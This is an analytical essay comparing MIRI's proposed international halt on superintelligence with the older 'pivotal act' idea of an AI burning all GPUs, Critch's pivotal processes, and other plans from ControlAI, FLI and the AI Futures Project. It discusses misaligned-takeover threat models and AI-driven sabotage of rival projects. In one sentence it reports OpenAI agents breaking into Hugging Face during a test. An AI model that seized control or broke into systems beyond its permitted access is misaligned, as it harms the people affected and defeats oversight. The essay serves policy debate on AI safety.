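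MIRI thinks policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if they understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI writes that it wants to "shatter" the Overton window (the range of ideas that people consider politically acceptable), which campaigners usually try to shift a little at a time.

Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and save MIRI's credibility for when it was needed. MIRI rejects this advice in its strategy, partly because the measures it wants are so large that "nothing but the full unvarnished message" will persuade people to adopt them. It accepts that, in the short term, officials may take it less seriously or stop inviting it.

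This attitude is much like that of the Arbital entry, which warns researchers against giving up a hard, decisive project for an easier one that only adds to a large pool. MIRI worries that legislators will likewise give up a halt for something easier. No one at MIRI has said that the strategy grew out of the older idea, and an organisation that had never heard of pivotal acts might write much the same thing if it believed that anything short of a halt would end in extinction. But MIRI moved from one plan to the other within a few years and under the same leading thinkers, so it seems likely that they kept the habit of looking for a single sufficient step.

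Yudkowsky was equally demanding when the book came out. He told the New York Times that he would call it a success if it helped to bring about an effective treaty, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. The Decoder concludes that he sees no value in lesser measures such as testing models, although his remark was about what would make the book a success. Scher and colleagues write in a more measured tone, but they too call a halt the only acceptable way to deal with the risk that misaligned AI takes over.

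Some of what MIRI has published does not fit an all-or-nothing reading. In its communications strategy, MIRI also asks governments and laboratories to install an off-switch, which it describes as a less dramatic request. It presents itself as one group among several and welcomes others' work organising protests and building demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, that some laws would be easier to pass and could lead to more ambitious ones. They add that they have much more to say about proposals that would address the core of the problem.

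The belief that only a halt will do also needs more support than MIRI has given it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates the book's case into its component claims and finds that the book argues "far less fully" for two of the claims a decision would require: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. Someone could agree that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone and still think that a combination of weaker measures would keep companies from building one. That person would see no single threshold that a policy has to reach.

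### Two governments and one threshold

One argument for seeing the halt as a decisive event is that it depends on very few actors. The United States and China would lead the coalition and decide by consensus, so the plan fails if either refuses. Two governments involve many more people than one laboratory, but the older pivotal-act plan did not always leave governments out. In one discussion of how a laboratory might carry out a pivotal act, participants considered an emergency pact with Singapore, though one doubted that so small a country could stop larger governments from seizing the project.

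The limits on training and chips would also change a great deal. They would destroy much less than an AI that burned all GPUs, since people could keep using existing chips and models. But the halt would go further than burning GPUs by requiring governments to restrict research as well.

The claim that everything must happen at one moment is harder to defend. MIRI expects to spend years on persuasion, and the draft agreement comes with a six-stage route. In the early stages, the two governments would set up secure channels and tell each other about their data centres. Arbital gives friendliness between nations as an example of a pool too broad to count, and most of this early work would probably fall under it. The danger would change little until the large training runs stopped, which would have to happen in both countries at about the same time.

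Partial success would then be worth little. If only one of the two governments stopped, or if both stopped without enforcing the halt abroad, developers elsewhere could carry on and the halt would only delay superintelligence. Unless somebody had a plan for using the delay, the same dangers would remain. The answers to all four questions therefore suggest that the halt is a fairly narrow plan, though there is some doubt about the timing.

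### A shared purpose and different means

The main weakness of this reading is that a pivotal act is defined by its effect. Arbital's definition covers both a secret team that improves humanity's chances overnight and governments that do so after years of public debate. A moratorium that works as MIRI hopes is therefore a pivotal act almost automatically. This does not mean that governments would have to act in secret, force the halt on everyone else, or trust an AI they could not check. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that many people and institutions could together bring about an equally large change.

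The means of a pivotal act can vary widely. In *We should think about the pivotal act again*, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory argues that burning all GPUs would not be enough, because people would build new ones and the AI would have to suppress humanity forever to stop them. He proposes instead that an aligned superintelligence demonstrate its capabilities without harming anyone, explain the danger and then switch itself off. People could then choose to regulate AI. Barten calls this a pivotal act as well, and it has the same purpose as burning GPUs but relies on consent rather than force. It still requires an aligned superintelligence, which MIRI does not expect anyone to be able to build in time.

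Yudkowsky may never have meant "pivotal act" to cover a treaty. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an introductory explanation, he has stressed that he intended the term for acts that involve powerful AI. The Arbital entry is broader, since it lists human enhancement without saying that an AI has to provide it.

In an earlier discussion, Yudkowsky gave a reason for connecting a halt with a pivotal act. He argued that if people could save the world without superintelligence, they could do it right away, but as far as he could tell no such act existed. By 2023 he was asking governments for a halt. He may have become more hopeful that people could manage it, or he may only have decided it was less hopeless than the alternatives. In either case, governments would first have to agree with each other, while an AI that burned GPUs would not need their agreement.

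## The case that a halt is a different kind of plan

Andrew Critch, who did research at MIRI in 2015 and 2016, criticised pivotal acts in two posts in 2022, largely because they would be done without other people's consent. He shares MIRI's fear that AI could cause human extinction, and he thinks humanity has to change course substantially. If his objections don't apply to an international halt, that is a good reason to see the halt as a different kind of plan.

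### A plan to shut down rivals by force

In his first post, Critch addressed people who believed that one team should build a safe AGI and use it to shut down every other AGI project. Some may have been joking, but he had met at least a dozen who were not. The team might hack into competitors' computers and destroy the data, or send tiny robots to wreck the hardware. It might also use AI to run media campaigns to get its competitors shut down by law, or demonstrate a dangerous ability and threaten to use it.

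Critch argued that such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Employees change jobs and talk, so rivals would probably hear of it. They would have reason to fear for their property, and even for their safety if the sabotage went wrong. They would then take more risks to finish their own AGI first.

The laboratory would also have trouble with its own staff. It would need people who could tolerate a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Critch expected such people to work badly with outsiders and, as the team grew, to distrust each other. The chief executive might worry that someone with a different idea of the greater good would leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Once the team had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to act before competitors could stop it or defend themselves.

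Critch also found a gap in the argument for the plan. Its supporters reasoned that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that another project would eventually build one if the first group with a safe AGI let the others continue. They concluded that the first group should destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted the premises, except that he would say the world, not the group, was letting the other projects continue. But he pointed out that the group could ask for help instead. Long before it had AGI, the group would probably develop other abilities that outsiders had thought impossible, and it could show these to influential people, who might then support regulation.

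He did not reject force altogether. He wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware quickly in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. One of the emergencies he had in mind was an irresponsible country developing AGI unsafely, which is close to the case in which MIRI's draft agreement allows military action. He objected to AGI developers being the ones to prepare such weapons.

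One reader replied that plans trade technical ability against political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence alone would need no political support, and a ruler with unlimited power would need no technology. Realistic plans need some of each. Critch liked this and added that technical ability mostly helps people act alone, while political ability mostly helps them respect the consent of others. In these terms, a pivotal act makes up for weak political ability with very advanced technology. MIRI's halt would need much less technology and far more political support.

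### The same outcome from many actors

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), separates the result of a pivotal act from whoever brings it about. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world that puts humanity on a safer path. Critch calls it a pivotal act when a single person, institution or AI system produces that outcome, and a pivotal distributed process, or pivotal process, when several states and companies each produce part of it.

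Critch gave the example of an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution imposed this system on the world, it would be carrying out a pivotal act. But one group could design the emitters, another could build them, and various governments could have them installed in their own territories. Critch said the example needed a lot more detail before it would make the world safe, but he asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would.

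He admitted that a pivotal process was usually harder to coordinate, and he did not predict that humanity would manage it. But he thought it was safer, because it could change the world piece by piece. He also thought it was easier in one way, because nobody would keep alarming the world with a plan to transform it alone, and no laboratory would have to staff itself with people who think like villains.

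### Yudkowsky's demand for details

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would use on countries that refused to submit, and whether they planned to kill political leaders who stood in the way. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. He wrote that nobody could judge whether Critch had a less scary proposal "until you make a less vague one."

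A commenter with a background in secure computer systems had similar doubts about the emitters, saying that nobody had explained what counts as evidence of a rogue AI, or how the system would tell one from human hackers or an intelligence agency. If the system was in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia, the system would presumably have to attack another country, possibly because of a false alarm. Another participant thought that a system quick to act on imprecise evidence would end up shutting down every computer, while a more hesitant one could easily miss a real rogue AI.

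Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but thought that, if anything saves the future, there is only about a 2 to 5 percent chance that it will be one of them. He expected something more local and sudden to be necessary. He also worried that a plan with many actors and steps would have more points of failure, and that its complexity would make the flaws harder to see. He mainly objected that Critch was making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, which would leave people unprepared if one turned out to be necessary. Another participant gave almost the same odds, 2 to 5 percent, to deliberately planned pivotal acts, and traced the disagreement to different expectations about whether large changes usually come from many small shifts or a few abrupt ones.

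Several people asked for a concrete pivotal process to compare with burning GPUs. One commenter said that if no other actor has the hardware to build AGI, it is clear why the world is safe, and doubted that any plausible process could bring this about. Someone else suggested that a process might aim for a world where nobody builds autonomous AGI until researchers have solved alignment. The reply was that this might be possible in theory, but a crash programme to solve the technical problem was much more likely to succeed.

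MIRI's draft agreement, published more than three years later, aims for nearly the outcome this commenter suggested. It is about as specific as Yudkowsky had demanded, naming who would do the monitoring, what they would look for and what would happen to countries that refused. Finding chips is easier than recognising a rogue AI from its behaviour, since inspectors can look for large clusters before anyone has built a dangerous system. If inspectors make a mistake, people still have to decide whether to act on it.

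The draft is less comforting on Yudkowsky's questions about violence, because it would let a member, as a last resort, bomb a data centre in a country that had never joined. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a pivotal process might look harsher once somebody wrote down the details. But even if governments never adopt it, the draft weakens the objection that no one could name a concrete process.

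### What *AGI Ruin* rules out

In his second post, Critch quoted with approval a passage from *AGI Ruin* in which Yudkowsky argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts". Such an act would have to meet three conditions:

- The AI that carries it out is so weak that it would be safe even without careful alignment.
- The act prevents every other AGI project from destroying the world a year later.
- People cannot simply do the same thing now and have to wait for AI.

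Yudkowsky argues that stopping every other project takes a lot of power. If people can't do it themselves, they need an AI that can do things they could not work out how to do, and such an AI is too capable to be safe merely by being weak. For example, he thought that using GPT-4 to spread good arguments on Twitter might be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's researchers from destroying the world six months later.

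He also did not think developers could train an AI for such a task in safe conditions. They could not let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. Its good behaviour would have to carry over from safe training to a very different and dangerous situation.

A treaty doesn't meet the third condition, since governments could sign one without waiting for better AI. The argument against weak pivotal acts therefore doesn't rule it out. A treaty avoids the need to align a very powerful system before using it, but an act that needs no AI can still be violent and unilateral. In one online discussion, for example, people considered whether launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory would count as pivotal.

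In the same passage, Yudkowsky assumed that people could not solve the problem right away because others of similar strength did not want it solved. This assumption depends on what other people want, so it would become false if the US and Chinese governments became frightened enough. MIRI is now trying to bring that about.

Earlier in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the danger unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. This is close to what the draft agreement attempts with its limits on chips and research. The essay is therefore compatible with MIRI's later plan, but it gives no reason to hope that a partial version would work.

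Critch drew a different lesson from the passage than Yudkowsky, who had concluded that someone needs to align a powerful AI. Critch argued that if any AI able to stop all other projects is dangerous, no single institution should try to stop them alone. Both conclusions fit the premise, and a person could accept both, but only Critch's leads directly to a plan that shares the work among many actors.

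### Consent, law and coercion

For the countries that join it, MIRI's halt has most of the features of a pivotal process. Each government would consent by signing, pass its own laws and gather the chips on its territory into facilities it controls. Taiwan and the Netherlands would also have an important part because of their role in making chips. Critch imagined something similar, with different governments installing their own parts of the immune system. The draft's proposed route also starts piecemeal, though the stop to large training runs would not be piecemeal.

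Inspectors and regulators would be doing lawful public work, so governments would not need to recruit people willing to break into other companies' property. The fear Critch described should also be weaker, because a country worried about the coalition can join it, while a company that expects a rival to destroy its hardware can do little except try to finish first. Coalition members would also be giving up superintelligence themselves, whereas a laboratory planning a pivotal act intends to keep its own AGI.

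Some of the fear would remain. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI considers a government that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it and decides to "dash for the finish line". Other governments might try to sabotage the project. If they had chips and were not sure sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. Critch had warned of the same reaction among companies. MIRI's main protection against it is to bring the countries with the most chips into the coalition before such a race can start.

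MIRI would first offer countries incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes. Poorer members would get technical help, and richer members would pay part of their costs. Countries that refused to join would be cut off from AI chips and might also lose access to raw materials, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

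A member could leave, but it would first have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other means of building superintelligence. The remaining members could still attack any superintelligence project it pursued afterwards, so withdrawal would not free it from the treaty's central prohibition. That is a weak form of consent, but a treaty that let any country leave and immediately resume large training runs would give the others little security.

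Enforcement might also depend on one government acting alone. MIRI's summary of the draft says members would not have to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Since the Council does not have to approve an attack in advance, a single powerful member could carry out the most violent part of the plan by itself. The country under attack would find this hard to distinguish from the unilateral force that Critch wanted to avoid.

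Its legal basis is uncertain too. Members can promise each other not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but that promise doesn't bind a country that never signed. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer their text only as an illustration.

A pivotal act could also respect the law more than the people Critch criticized had in mind. In a later discussion, one participant sketched rules for a team that had an aligned AI but could not get other countries to cooperate. The team would break international law only to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, and then only as far as necessary. It would also promise never to make people regret having supported the project or having failed to oppose it. Another participant thought MIRI had made a big mistake by discussing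 pivotal acts without saying that anyone should try to follow laws.

The draft agreement contains a similar exception. The two plans differ more in who decides whether the exception applies. A laboratory would judge its own emergency, perhaps in secret, while a government acting under the draft would have to justify itself to the public and to the Council. These checks might not restrain the United States or China much, but they are better than none.

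The halt meets Critch's description fairly well. Many institutions would do the work, most of them by consent, and no AI developer would be in charge. The use of force does not disqualify it, since he accepted that someone might have to destroy the hardware of an irresponsible country. The power of two governments over everyone else is a more serious problem. Each could block the other, so together they are not quite the single actor he warned about, but a small country outside the coalition might see little difference.

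### Critch on pauses and regulation since 2022

Critch later wrote, in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), that it was a good idea to pause the development of superintelligence through collective agreements between individuals, states or companies. He had been an early signatory of the open letter asking for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky had refused to sign it, although he wrote in his TIME article that such a moratorium would be better than none. So by the spring of 2023, their views were closer than they had been in the argument about the immune system.

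In the same post, Critch gave humanity less than a 10 percent chance of surviving the next fifty years without a major international effort to regulate AI. He thought an adequate effort was unlikely but worth pursuing. He also repeated his opposition to pivotal acts, arguing that powerful people and institutions usually increase the danger when they pursue grand strategies of their own instead of trying to work well as part of society. He evidently did not consider an international agreement to pause such a strategy.

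By October 2024, Critch was asking for a narrower prohibition. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he called for regulation that would allow a broad range of AI applications while "rigidly prohibiting uncontrolled intelligence explosions", meaning fully automated AI research and development. MIRI's halt would cover this but would also stop human researchers from training more capable models, which Critch's proposal might allow. Both of his statements predate MIRI's draft. They are evidence that he likes the general approach, but they don't show what he would think of the Council or of attacks on countries outside the agreement.

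He also worries about a danger that a halt would only postpone. In 2024 he estimated a 35 percent chance that humanity would go extinct from losing control of one of the first AGI systems. He estimated a further 50 percent chance of a slower extinction, in which obedient AI systems take over industry after industry until the economy no longer needs or supports people. Some of the people in charge would accept this, so solving technical alignment would not prevent it. If Critch is right, governments would have to use a halt to prepare for much more than building a superintelligence safely.

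### How each plan fails

A failed pivotal act could kill everyone. The AI would need enough power to stop all other projects, and that much power could do enormous harm if the AI had the wrong goals. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core that stays safe only while its engineers actively keep it safe. He would accept a less than 50% chance of an AGI killing more than a billion people if it could carry out a pivotal task, because he thought the world was headed for something far worse. A laboratory that pursued a pivotal act but never attempted it could still do damage by frightening its rivals into going faster.

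If negotiations for a halt failed, AI companies would usually continue as before. Campaigners would have lost time and perhaps some credibility, and a government might have learned which of its rivals was least willing to stop. But the diplomats could try again, at least until someone built a superintelligence. Any secure channels or records of data centres they had created might still be useful.

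An agreement that took effect and then broke down would be more dangerous than one nobody signed. MIRI warns that under partial adoption the most cautious developers slow down while reckless ones race ahead, and that this increases the chance of extinction or war. The coalition would then need increasingly invasive countermeasures. If it attacked a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, the treaty's failure could become a catastrophe, though some people would probably survive.

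Writers also disagree about whether a halt might become permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restart after a pause, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people won't forget about a technology that could be so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. Even if wolajacy is right about investors, their reluctance would be easier to reverse than extinction.

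In his exchange with Critch, Bensinger pointed out that a "safer" plan can mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster or one that is less likely to be followed by a disaster. His example was the American regulators who restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by limiting testing. A failed negotiation is clearly safer than a failed pivotal act in the first sense. Whether it is safer in the second sense depends on how likely the continuing race is to end in extinction. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost certain, so for him a failed negotiation may only mean that extinction comes later. Someone who puts the risk at 10 or 20 percent has much more to lose from a botched pivotal act, and so has far more reason to prefer the treaty.

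## Campaigners and forecasters who plan for several routes to a slowdown

MIRI's plan depends on the United States and China signing one treaty and keeping it. Several other groups fear superintelligence for much the same reasons as MIRI, and most want a treaty too. They differ in what they would do first and in how much they could still achieve if the two governments never agreed.

### Campaigns aimed at legislators and the public

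ControlAI, a campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, mainly lobbies legislators. Its staff meet them to explain the danger and ask them to support a public statement. In Britain, the statement's supporters asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a halt. Miotti (2026) went further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The article appeared in TIME two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

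ControlAI also wants a treaty, so that no country has to hold back alone. If governments never negotiated one, the legislators ControlAI had persuaded could still vote for national restrictions. These would matter most in countries with leading laboratories, since a British ban would not stop a training run in California.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it organised a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports going ahead. MIRI's conditions for ending a halt concern safety and misuse. FLI also requires strong public support, so even a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would stay banned if most people did not want it. The one-sentence statement leaves open who would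 decide whether scientists agreed and how to measure public support.

FLI does not ask governments to wait for each other. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, its president, Anthony Aguirre, listed what every country should do immediately. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked for:

- licences that companies can get only by guaranteeing that a system is safe and controllable, both before they develop it and before they release it;
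- liability for AI companies, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- exclusion from the national market of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

A country could adopt any of these alone, and the last would give it some power over foreign companies. If the European Union shut an American company out of its market, the company would lose customers regardless of the US government's position. But the company might accept the loss if it expected superintelligence to be worth more than European sales. These measures would make careless development more expensive in many places, but would not prevent it anywhere unless the country hosting the laboratory took part.

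The Center for AI Safety is the nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023. It now supports Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge aimed at a much larger audience. YouTube creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers promote the pledge, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Signers call for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and give a postcode so that the campaign can send their signature to their representative. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026.

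Team Human believes governments will not act until they see how much the public cares. Once they see it, the campaign wants them to track and guard AI chips, as they already track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. The United States, China and other major nations would then agree to slow down together, and a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check on them. The campaign also endorses FLI's two conditions for building superintelligence, so it supports something close to MIRI's halt, even though its slogan is about a slowdown.

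Creators gave different reasons for signing the pledge. One mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, another the environment, and a third misinformation. The pledge is almost the opposite of MIRI's communications strategy, since people can sign it without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone. That makes it much easier to spread. It may also make signers easier for politicians to satisfy, because someone who signed to stop deepfakes could be content with a law against them.

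The campaign cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, as one example of past cooperation. Its first version only required countries to cut their use of the main harmful chemicals by about half, and later amendments phased them out. Governments might build an AI agreement the same way, but only if a partial agreement leaves them time to negotiate the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt there is enough time.

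### A slowdown in which AI keeps improving

The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The nonprofit's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what its six authors would like to happen instead. In its announcement, the nonprofit called its preferred path, Plan A, "the least bad plan we currently know of" and stressed that it was a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the authors want to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

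*What Is AI 2040?* (2026), by Ryuta Hamamoto of the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, summarises the scenario and its supplements in detail. By his account, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts, partly because it fears what the Americans might do if they reached superintelligence first. Large owners of AI chips declare their purchases and sales, and each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training runs stop during the deal's first year, while people go on using existing models. Most of the world has joined by the end of that year.

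So far this looks like MIRI's draft agreement, but in 2030 the members restart research under common rules. They make almost all AI research public, so that outsiders can see how each company trains its models and raise the alarm. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Regulators let AI improve slowly until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field, then hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment. They do not allow a careful advance to superintelligence until 2040.

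The members also try to deter each other from breaking the deal. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips before they could. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Under this arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, a government that broke the deal would lose much of its own computing power, but few people would die.

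Plan A allows far more hidden computing power than MIRI's draft. Within a year, inspectors must account for every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, which Hamamoto puts at about 2,800 H100s. MIRI's limit is 16 H100s. By the end of that year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of the total. By Hamamoto's figure, that would be 2.8 million H100s, enough to exceed MIRI's training ceiling in minutes.

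The authors can accept this because the companies working openly have about a hundred times as much computing power and keep improving their own models. The authors think a secret project would need more than a decade to overtake them. Under MIRI's halt, nobody is advancing openly, so a secret project only has to pass the point where the halt began. This gives MIRI good reason to look for much smaller clusters, and it makes the halt harder to enforce than a slowdown.

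Making research public has its own danger. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader wanted penalties for spreading new discoveries, in case somebody published a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. A third pointed out that secrecy would leave only the American and Chinese governments with such a method, and each could then use it without telling the other. Publication and secrecy both fail if someone finds a very efficient method, which is why MIRI's draft restricts the research itself.

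### Why its authors prefer a slowdown to a halt

*AI 2040* also contains a shorter scenario called Plan S, for "Shut it all down", in which governments stop all progress at the frontier. The group is sympathetic to the idea, and now links to MIRI's draft agreement when it writes about Plan S. In the same discussion, someone replying on behalf of the AI Futures Project called the idea "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A".

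They still recommend Plan A, mainly because they expect any deal to break down eventually. One of them estimated elsewhere that an international deal has a 35 to 40 percent chance of dissolving or losing most of its effect within five years. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 40 percent chance of lasting ten years and 15 percent of lasting twenty. These longer-term figures could be too low, since a deal that survived its first years might become sturdier, but they are still discouraging for a halt that may need to last for decades.

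If a deal collapsed after three years of Plan A, researchers would have spent those years studying better AI systems and using them to work on alignment, while a halt of the same length would have given them the time but less useful research. The same author also guessed, without being confident, that better AI would help governments maintain a deal by producing new ways to verify it.

Critics of Plan A think it asks too much of regulators. Under a halt, officials only have to refuse new training until nearly everyone agrees that it is safe. Under Plan A, they must judge again and again whether the next model is safe, while companies press them to approve it and enormous data centres stand ready. One commenter thought this would take much better government than anyone had reason to expect. Another doubted that alignment research is held back by a lack of the work AI does well. If that doubt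 is right, letting AI improve would add danger without much progress on alignment. Plan A accepts some of this criticism, granting that a halt is simpler and that inexpert regulators would be less likely to botch it.

The two groups also hope for different things from the extra time. Soares and Yudkowsky want it mainly so that enhanced humans can solve alignment. When a reader asked why the shutdown scenario left out human enhancement, its author replied that enhancement was only one of several ways for the world to become better prepared, and worried that enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster. The group's preferred version of Plan S would last at least three to five years, after which AI would improve again, more slowly than in Plan A, whereas MIRI has not set a period for its halt.

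Someone who agrees with MIRI about how hard alignment is, and thinks governments could keep a promise for thirty years, should prefer the halt. Plan A looks better to someone with more hope for alignment and less for governments. *Plan A* (Larsen et al., 2026) asks for other proposals to be written out as detailed scenarios, because a plan that nobody has worked through concretely is more likely to contain hidden contradictions. MIRI has written the more detailed legal text but has said much less about what the twentieth year of a halt would be like.

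### If China refuses

MIRI's main fallback is an off-switch that governments could use later. The AI Futures Project has considered several worse outcomes and estimated how each would end. The middle columns below give estimates by one author, Eli Lifland, assuming someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column shows how likely five of the authors think each plan is to happen. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with the wrong goals seize control.

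| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and uses the time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
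| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Hamamoto reports that Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact figures but was confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors disagree widely, with estimates of the risk of takeover under Plan C ranging from about 20 percent to about 70 percent. The table has no figures for Plan S.

In the scenario, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. By August 2026, the group had begun to think the reverse order might be better. It suggested, among other things, a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, or a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research. It argued that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer leaked algorithms.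 A domestic law would therefore have some value even without a treaty.

On 1 December 2026, the group set out a branching plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had rejected a pause. Lifland would start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal along the lines of either Plan A or Plan S.

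The United States would resume development only if the negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. In that case, which is Plan B, it would still go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down as well. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so a domestic pause can open the negotiations but not replace them.

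The last branch is hard to apply because somebody has to decide that China will never agree, and the evidence will probably be unclear. A Chinese government that is bargaining hard may look much like one that has decided to refuse, and American companies losing money during the pause would have a financial incentive to conclude that it has refused.

The prospect of Plan B also affects the talks that come before it. *AI 2040* describes the plan escalating from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and rates the risk of war as high. If Chinese officials knew that sabotage was the alternative, they might be more willing to sign. They might also move their most important work to hidden sites before the talks had properly begun. Critch warned of a similar effect from laboratories that plan to destroy their rivals' hardware, though the United States would at least have offered a deal first.

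### One company pausing alone

In the autumn of 2026, some people argued that the companies most worried about AI should stop without waiting for anyone. Scott Alexander opposed them in *Against SURA*, using his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He had helped write *AI 2040* and had launched it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *Introducing Plan A*.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition, under which safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. On this view, worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and a worried country should restrict AI even if its rivals do not. Alexander added that people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

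Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he thinks much of humanity's chance depends on which companies are ahead and how much they care about safety. As Mowshowitz reconstructs the argument, if the careful companies stop and their careful employees leave, less careful companies will build superintelligence. Campaigners would then have ruined the fallback of having careful companies ahead, and might not even have made a global pause more likely. Alexander wants people to work for the pause and prepare for the fallback at the same time.

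The figures from *AI 2040* support him in one respect, because anyone who believes anything like them should care a great deal about what happens without a deal. If we multiply the middle of each range in the table's last column by Lifland's chance of avoiding a takeover under that plan, and add the five results, we get about a 35 percent chance of avoiding one. Plan A accounts for less than a fifth of that. Even if Plan A had a 15 percent chance of happening, the top of its range, it would account for only a little over a quarter. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines one author's estimates with ranges from five authors and leaves out a full shutdown.

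The same figures don't show that campaigners should put the fallback first. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by about half a point. Making each of the other four plans one point safer would raise it by about 0.8 points. The better use of effort depends on how hard each change is to achieve, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

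Mowshowitz agrees that the fallback matters and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he disputes that stopping hurts it much. He argues that a resignation that alarms the public may help a global pause and also push the remaining companies to be more careful, so the overall effect on the fallback is unclear. He also thinks people need a very good reason to help build something that might kill everyone.

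The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety takes money and time that a company can spare only when it is ahead. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind them would catch up, and then everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker writes that his views are independent of it. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so a pause is less urgent for him than for most people in the dispute.

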